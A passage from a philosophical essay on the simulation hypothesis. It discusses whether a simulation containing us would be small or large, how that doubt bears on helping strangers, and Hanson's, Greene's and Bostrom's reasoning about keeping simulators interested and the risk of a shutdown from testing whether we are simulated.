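Schwitzgebel and Chalmers have argued over the same issue in terms of size and duration. In *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, Schwitzgebel (2024) argues that we should not be at all confident that a simulation containing us would be large enough for most of our everyday beliefs to be true. He suggests that the chance of its being too small might be 10%, 50% or even 90%. Today's simulations are mostly small games and scientific models, and planet-sized ones, such as climate models, treat people only in the aggregate. A simulation of a few dozen people listening to a philosophy talk would not need to include North America. If someone checked the sports news on their phone, the simulators could fake it for a few minutes. They could also simulate one city, invent the news from elsewhere, and rewrite the memories of anyone who noticed a mistake.

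Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that the memories have to come from somewhere. Suppose only New York exists, and he remembers a long video call with Schwitzgebel in California. To produce Schwitzgebel's half of the conversation, the simulators would need something close to a full simulation of him. Schwitzgebel would talk about other people, who might appear on video themselves, and soon the simulators would need to simulate billions of people. Chalmers therefore thinks a simulation is likely to be either very large or tiny, such as one person thinking alone in a room for a few minutes.

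Chalmers then argues that even if there are a million tiny simulations for every large one, at least a thousand times as many people live in large simulations as in tiny ones, because each large one contains billions of people. Schwitzgebel had objected that cost considerations "loom large". Chalmers answers that he has already allowed for cost by assuming so many more tiny simulations.

Chalmers has allowed for only part of this. If the resources a simulation needs depend on the number of minds in it, the resources for one simulation of a billion people could run a billion simulations of one person each. By assuming only a million one-person simulations for each large one, Chalmers in effect assumes that simulators devote a thousand times as many resources to large simulations. He argues that large simulations have clearer scientific uses and that there is little obvious reason to simulate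 a person with few memories sitting in a room. This is a guess about motives, and counting the people simulated doesn't support it.

Tiny simulations cost even less if they are brief. For the price of simulating one person for fifty years, someone could simulate about 2.6 million people for ten minutes each. Briefly simulated people would then far outnumber long-lived ones, but both groups would have the same total minutes of experience. Counting minutes instead of people seems better for someone asking whether their present experience belongs to a brief simulation, and it is close to Dainton's approach, which uses days.

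Chalmers also sets aside simulations in which the simulators edit people's minds. He regards mind editing as a separate skeptical problem, since someone could tamper with a brain outside a simulation too. That is reasonable when the question is whether simulation itself leads to skepticism. But a person deciding whether to send money to a distant city needs to know whether the city exists, regardless of whether the doubt comes from simulation or mind control.

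He also considers language models as possible stand-ins for people. Schwitzgebel has built one that imitates the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and some people could not tell short samples of its writing from Dennett's own. Such stand-ins would be much more convincing than Hanson's extras. Chalmers responds that they would be detailed simulations of a kind, and that convincing human behavior may not be possible without consciousness.

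Chalmers has more reason than Schwitzgebel to follow Hanson's advice, even though he is more optimistic about the size of a simulation containing us. He allows at least a 10% chance that it would be small and thinks it at least 25% likely that we are simulated, so he should think it at least 2.5% likely that we are in a small simulation. Schwitzgebel thinks it only 0.1% to 1% likely that we are simulated at all, so even if he thought a simulation containing us was 90% likely to be small, his figure would be at most 0.9%.

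### What a doubt about strangers changes

Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that a given stranger is fake, twice the minimum that follows from Chalmers's figures. If helping a real stranger is worth 100 and helping a fake one is worth nothing, the expected value of helping this one is 95. The doubt changes your choice only if the alternative was worth between 95 and 100. A donor who believes that a distant charity does twice as much good per dollar as a local one should still prefer it, by 1.9 to 1, even if they are certain that only the distant people might be fake. The local charity would be the better choice only if the distant people were more than 50% likely to be fake.

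So when a choice is nearly tied, the doubt can be a reason to favor people close at hand, because a small simulation is more likely to include them. Tomasik says this may be the first good justification for giving slightly more moral weight to people near us. It doesn't justify Corbin's behavior. Even Corbin, who imagined being certain, would have stayed polite for practical reasons. Someone with a 5% doubt has those reasons too, along with a 95% chance of hurting a real person.

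The possibility that you are simulated favors pleasures you can have tonight over both saving for yourself and helping distant people, so it doesn't favor selfishness in general. In Hanson's party simulation, neither Ethiopia nor your retirement exists. Adding to your pension and giving to famine relief would both be worthless there, so the possibility that you are in it doesn't change how the two compare.

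## Keeping the simulators interested and avoiding shutdown

Someone who suspects their simulation will be short can plan for a short life or try to make the simulation last longer. Most of the rest of Hanson's advice is about the second option, which requires more guesswork than his advice about saving and charity because it works only if the simulators notice what people do and respond to it.

### Research or entertainment

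Much of this advice assumes an audience. Hanson guessed that most historical simulations would be for entertainment. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, the philosopher Preston Greene (2018) thinks we are at least as likely to be in one built for research. Interest in simulations today seems to him split between entertainment and research, and research needs many more runs. Someone who wants to experience the First World War needs only one simulation or a few, but a researcher studying its causes has to run a very large number with different starting conditions and look for trends.

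If there were as many research projects as entertainment projects, and each research project took 1,000 runs while each entertainment project took one, about 99.9% of simulations would be for research. But an entertainment project may need a separate run for each customer. Millions of people play the same popular game today, each in their own copy, and a million guests who each want a private party would need a million simulations. Counting people instead of simulations again supports Greene's view, since one run of the war with a billion people in it has as many inhabitants as 20 million parties of fifty. Neither purpose is clearly dominant, so advice that works only if the simulation has an audience should carry much less weight.

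### Looking likely to grow rich

Hanson's advice about wealth applies even if the simulators aren't watching for entertainment. If our descendants became rich and powerful, and they prefer to simulate worlds that resemble their own recorded history, then people who want their world to continue should want it to look likely to become rich too.

This reasoning has a gap. Simulators' preferences about which worlds to simulate affect which simulations they start, but give the inhabitants a reason to act only if the simulators also keep checking that each simulation resembles the world they wanted and stop those that drift away. Greene's researchers might let history diverge, since they deliberately change the starting conditions to see what happens. Bradbury suggested in 2001 that simulators might want to see how many ways civilizations can "crash and burn". Finney also gives examples of simulators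 who find a familiar history boring or who force events along a fixed path.

Wealth could also be dangerous. Bostrom suggests that simulators might shut us down when we were about to become posthuman and require far more computing power to simulate. If so, the safest world would always look promising but never become rich enough to need vast computing power. In a later FAQ, Bostrom suggests that simulators could instead stop a civilization from using too much computing power, or end the civilization without ending the people in it.

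One person has almost no influence over whether the world looks likely to grow rich, and most people already want it to grow rich. Following Hanson's advice on this point would therefore change very little, even if his guess about the simulators were right.

### Pivotal events and exceptional people

Hanson argues that if simulators are especially interested in the turning points of their history, you should think it more likely that the people and events around you will prove pivotal. He also advises trying to make them pivotal, so that the simulators are less likely to remove you from the simulation or end it.

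The belief is the better supported of the two. Suppose one person in ten is simulated, and that one unsimulated person in 1,000 lives close to a pivotal event, but one simulated person in five does, because simulators choose the interesting parts of history. Someone who had not yet considered their own circumstances should put their chance of living close to such an event at about 2.1%, instead of 0.1%. Someone who then finds that they do live close to one should be about 96% sure that they are simulated.

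Bostrom discusses this reverse inference in his FAQ under the question "What if one is Elon Musk?" An extremely prominent person might wonder how they came to hold a one-in-billions position. If many simulations simulate only a few important people in full detail and the people around them more crudely, then famous people have a disproportionate share of all human experience. Bostrom thinks this could give them an extra reason to believe they are simulated, though he calls the epistemology "murky".

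Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made a half-joking version of the inference in the 2001 mailing-list discussion. He thought it "more than usually plausible" that he was a simulation, because he might become a celebrity and was one of the few historical figures who might consent to being simulated without being told. He assumed future law would require this consent.

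The inference is difficult to make because nobody knows what fraction of people are simulated. Suppose a celebrity thinks it 70% likely that nobody ever runs simulations, and 30% likely that simulators run a million complete copies of human history plus a billion simulations of the celebrity alone. In the second case, a bus driver is almost certainly simulated, because there are a million simulated drivers for each original. A bus driver with the same estimates should therefore think it about 30% likely that he is simulated. The celebrity's figure should also be about 30%, because the extra billion simulations only slightly raise a probability that is already close to 100% in the second case.

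To assign a higher probability to being simulated, the celebrity would have to treat their own fame as evidence that simulations exist. But an unsimulated history would also include famous people. Fame is evidence for simulations only if the celebrity reasons as if they were randomly drawn from all people, much as in the doomsday argument, and Bostrom's indifference principle does not require that.

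Being famous matters more if complete simulations are rare. One version of Hanson's model of fading interest gave 0.006 simulated people of our era for each original person. If half of those simulated people were copies of the most famous one in a million, each famous person would have 3,000 simulated copies, and someone who seemed to be famous would be 99.97% likely to be simulated. Everyone else's chance would be about 0.3%. A famous person who thought it only 5% likely that simulators favor celebrities this strongly should have a credence of 5% to 6% that they are simulated. Fame can therefore raise a person's credence a lot, but not much above their credence that such simulations exist.

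None of this shows that bringing about a pivotal event helps. People in simulations are often near such events because the simulators chose to simulate those events, and creating a new one does not change that choice. Creating one would help only if the simulators decide whom to keep while the simulation is running. In a replay of recorded history, nobody could create a new event. Yudkowsky noted that if he was in such a replay, he was writing his email because it was in the historical record, and he saw no reason to dwell on the possibility.

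Being close to a pivotal event might shorten a person's life, since the simulation may stop when the event is over. Hanson therefore suggests trying to keep an especially interesting event from ending. That would be harmless at a party, but if the event were a war, prolonging it would kill people because of a guess about the simulators.

### Drama and famous people

Hanson says that if the simulators want entertainment, you should want to be entertaining. Tastes change, so he recommends features that good stories share across cultures. He suggests being "funny, outrageous, violent, sexy, strange, pathetic, heroic", or in one word, dramatic. He thinks even martyrdom might be good for you, if your story is so compelling that other descendants want to simulate you as well.

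The martyr gets more simulations but a shorter life in each. That suits only someone who wants to be simulated repeatedly, as Finney imagined. Hanson doesn't explain why a person who dies for the sake of the story should value another run that they won't remember.

Drama also does harm whether or not anyone is watching. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that you are simulated, and that a tenth of simulated people have an audience that keeps or drops them according to how amusing they are. Your chance of having such an audience is then 2%, so an outrageous act is worthwhile only if its benefit, should the audience exist, is more than 50 times the harm it does. Staying alive might be worth that much, but only if your act changes the audience's decision. A joke at dinner does no harm, so you need much less reason to make one than to start a fight.

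Hanson's advice about famous people applies to simulations that the simulators enter themselves, for example to attend a millennium party as a film star. If these players prefer famous roles and tend to end simulations they aren't enjoying, it makes sense to keep the famous people around you happy, or at least interested. If players also keep the characters they find interesting, it makes sense to try to be interesting yourself.

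The advice to keep famous people interested assumes that simulators play characters in their simulations, prefer famous ones, and quit when bored. If these assumptions were independent and each had an even chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight. Players who have forgotten that they are in a simulation can't decide to quit when bored, so someone outside would have to monitor their mood. Most people also rarely meet anyone famous. Still, being good company takes so little effort that even a small chance of a benefit can justify it. Brooks turned the advice into "suck up to celebrities", but flattery might soon bore a player.

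### Praise, and the conflict with drama

The last motive Hanson considers is that our descendants may "like to play a moral God", rewarding and punishing simulated people for how they lived. If so, you might do well to work out what people willing to play God would consider moral, and live a life they would praise. He doubts that they would value humility much, though he concedes that morality is often inconsistent.

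This clashes with the advice to be violent and outrageous. Hanson attaches a separate "if" to each suggestion and never says what to do when two of them conflict, but his rule of averaging over possible simulations can resolve the conflict. Violence helps you only if the simulators enjoy it. It hurts you if they are moral judges, and it usually hurts you and others if nobody is watching. Heroism could please both kinds of simulators and is admirable in an unsimulated world too. Averaging over the possibilities therefore favors drama that is also praiseworthy.

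The advice to live a praiseworthy life also conflicts with the advice to care less about others. Finney pointed out that our descendants may share moral views common today and may punish people who act uncaringly. In the earlier example, a 5% chance that a stranger was fake reduced the expected value of helping them from 100 to 95. If there is also a 10% chance that simulators who use fake people would reward your kindness with something worth 1,000, the expected value returns to 100. Simulators who judge character would have little reason to care whether the person you helped was real, since you couldn't tell.

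Bostrom extends the idea to the simulators, who may also be in a simulation. They would have to consider that someone may be judging them, perhaps on moral grounds. Even a civilization that nobody is simulating could not be sure of this, so it would have some reason to behave ethically. Bostrom adds that this gives everybody else more reason to behave ethically, in "a truly virtuous circle", presumably because simulators with a reason to be moral are more likely to treat their simulated people according to moral standards. The result could be a universal ethical rule that everyone has a selfish reason to obey.

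The circle can only strengthen an existing belief in moral judges. If nobody at any level had reason to expect simulators to reward good behavior, uncertainty about who is simulated would give nobody an extra reason to behave well. Greene thinks posthuman moral beliefs are especially hard to predict because people's beliefs already differ so widely. Bostrom's FAQ offers a modest reason to expect familiar standards, which is that the simulators might be descended from people who held them.

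In the draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom applies similar reasoning to machine superintelligence. He argues that simulators may belong to a "cosmic host" of powerful beings whose norms give us moral and prudential reasons to create a superintelligence that would respect them.

### Suspecting a simulation and proving it

Finally, Hanson suggests that if simulators tend to end a simulation once enough people in it are confident they are simulated, those who want to live long should try to keep too many others from finding out. According to Brooks, Hanson worried that a world where everyone knew would start to look staged.

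Walker, the editor who later published the essay, had argued on the mailing list that if we are in a simulation, the simulators evidently want it to be "single blind", like an experiment whose subjects don't know which treatment they are getting. Hanson replied that he had considered and rejected this idea. He argued that if the simulators' real history included many people who believed they were simulated, a similar number in a simulation should be all right, and too few might even be a problem.

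Walker replied that whether we should follow Hanson's advice depends on the experimenters' motives. If they want to study people who don't know they are simulated, and they end simulations whose inhabitants find out, we should act as if we were not simulated. If they want to see what happens when people find out, Hanson's advice might be correct. Walker doubted that any evidence could show which motive they have, though he would take the advice more seriously if the stars rearranged themselves to spell out that the world was a simulation.

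Hanson responded the next morning by distinguishing suspicion from proof. Simulators studying their own history will want many people to suspect that they are simulated, as many people in that history did, but they won't want anyone to have proof, because the claim was false in the original history and so nobody could have proved it. Simulators who want accuracy therefore have no reason to mind an essay like Hanson's, though this doesn't answer Walker's point about other motives.

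Brooks contrasts Hanson's warning with Bostrom's view that it would be fine for everyone to know. Bostrom reasoned that people in the original history presumably had "these crazy ideas" too, so a realistic simulation would include them. Hanson's published essay includes the same point about real history, which removes most of the need for secrecy, so the two men largely agreed. Brooks reports the warning without this qualification.

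### Running simulations of our own

Greene worries more about what people might do than about what they might believe. One danger he sees is that we might run ancestor simulations ourselves. Every calculation inside a simulation uses the simulators' own computer, so if simulated people run simulations whose inhabitants run simulations in turn, the demand for computing power has no natural limit. Programmers today usually end a runaway program. Simulators could instead alter the simulated world so that such computers don't work, or so that nobody wants to build them, but changes this large could make a research simulation useless.

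Greene illustrates the danger with Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her past life. To prevent endless nesting, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. Margaret would love to see the results, but she may be simulated herself, in which case running the program would kill her. Greene sets the value of running it at 1 if she is the original and −1 if she is simulated, and the value of not running it at 0.

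The simulated Margarets reason as the original does, so each one's choice is evidence about what the others choose. If Margaret runs the program, the original probably did too, and Margaret is probably a copy. With one million copies facing the same choice, her chance of being the original would be one in 1,000,001, so the expected value of running the program would be almost −1. According to evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what is likely to be true if you do it, she should not run the program.

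She has trouble getting stable advice from causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would cause. Running the program seems more dangerous as she becomes more certain that she will run it, and safer as she becomes more certain that she won't, because she is then more likely to be the original. Greene thinks that running the program is irrational either way. He adds that if she expects to refrain for reasons the original would share, she can conclude that she is probably not simulated, and she had little reason to write the program.

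We are less certain than Margaret that running simulations would be fatal, but we also have much more to lose. Greene appeals to the principle that scientists should not run an experiment unless it is extremely unlikely to destroy us. He says that if physicists had found even a 0.001% chance that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the world, only extreme benefits could have justified using it. With eight billion people alive, that risk amounts to 80,000 expected deaths.

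Greene argues partly that people about to start their own ancestor simulations have the most reason to think they are in one. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2021) rejects the common assumption that running simulations must raise the odds of being in one. If Thomas is right, Greene's warning is weaker, but it still has some force because starting a simulation could cause a shutdown if we were already in one.

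According to Bostrom's guide *The Simulation Argument*, Jenkins's paper *Historical Simulations* (2006) expects simulators to stop when the technology for running such simulations becomes widespread. Jenkins estimates that this will happen around 2050 and concludes that planning beyond that date is futile. This conclusion requires near-certainty both that we are simulated and that the simulators follow this rule. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that both were true would discount their plans for 2060 by about a tenth.

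### Testing whether we are simulated

The other danger Greene describes is a successful physical test. The physicists Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage proposed looking for signs in high-energy cosmic rays that space is built on a grid, as it might be in a simple simulation. Greene compares such a test to finding out whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. If the test finds nothing, we learn very little, because no observation could show that we are not simulated. If it succeeds, the discovery could change history so much that our simulation is no longer useful to researchers, and they might end it.

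Let s be the chance that the test finds proof, K the value of knowing that we are simulated, t the chance that the discovery causes a shutdown, and D the harm of a shutdown. If a negative result is worth almost nothing, the value of the test is roughly

s × (K − t × D)

The test is worth doing only if K, the value of the knowledge, is greater than t × D, where t is the chance that a successful test causes a shutdown and D is the harm a shutdown would do. If a shutdown would be a million times as bad as the knowledge is good, t must be below one in a million. The small chance of success, s, doesn't help justify the test, because it reduces the expected benefit and the expected harm equally.

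Critics often tell Greene that this resembles Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite. He answers that he uses only finite values and a specific hypothesis about the simulators, so people can debate the numbers. He thinks Hanson's essay is more like the Wager because it asks how to please our creators, but he notes that the essay doesn't rely on infinite rewards either.

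Braddon-Mitchell and Latham (2024), in *Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes*, argue that t is very small. They think people would still care about climate change, wars and their careers after learning that they were simulated, so history would barely change. An unsimulated civilization could also wrongly conclude from bad science that it was simulated, and researchers might want to know what would happen then. Simulators who suspect that they are simulated themselves would have even more reason to watch people discover that they are in a simulation, and might even end simulations where this seemed unlikely to happen. They conclude that extreme caution gives no guidance, because it counts against both testing and not testing.

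Their argument gives a reason to think a shutdown is less likely, but it doesn't show that the chance is as low as one in a million. The two dangers also aren't obviously equal, since simulators who would end a simulation because nobody inside tested it seem stranger than researchers who discard spoiled data. Even so, the case against testing depends on a guess about the simulators' motives, as does the case for being entertaining.

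Bostrom agrees with Greene that we should probably not run a test that would give a clear answer, but he doubts that anyone can design one. Advanced simulators would have little reason to use a uniform grid for the whole universe, and they could fake the readings on our instruments. He also thinks trying to hack the simulation would be foolish because it can't work, and more foolish if it could. He compares it to banging two rocks together to set off a nuclear explosion.

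Bostrom considers philosophical argument safe because simulated and unsimulated civilizations would both engage in it and reach the same conclusions. It therefore gives simulators no reason to think their simulation has departed from the history they are studying. Hanson had told Walker much the same thing in 2001, but Bostrom's reasoning also corrects the warning in Hanson's essay. Even if argument convinced everyone that they were simulated, it could have convinced people in an unsimulated world too. Simulators who want a realistic history would care less about how many people believe they are simulated than about whether those people have evidence that could exist only in a simulation.
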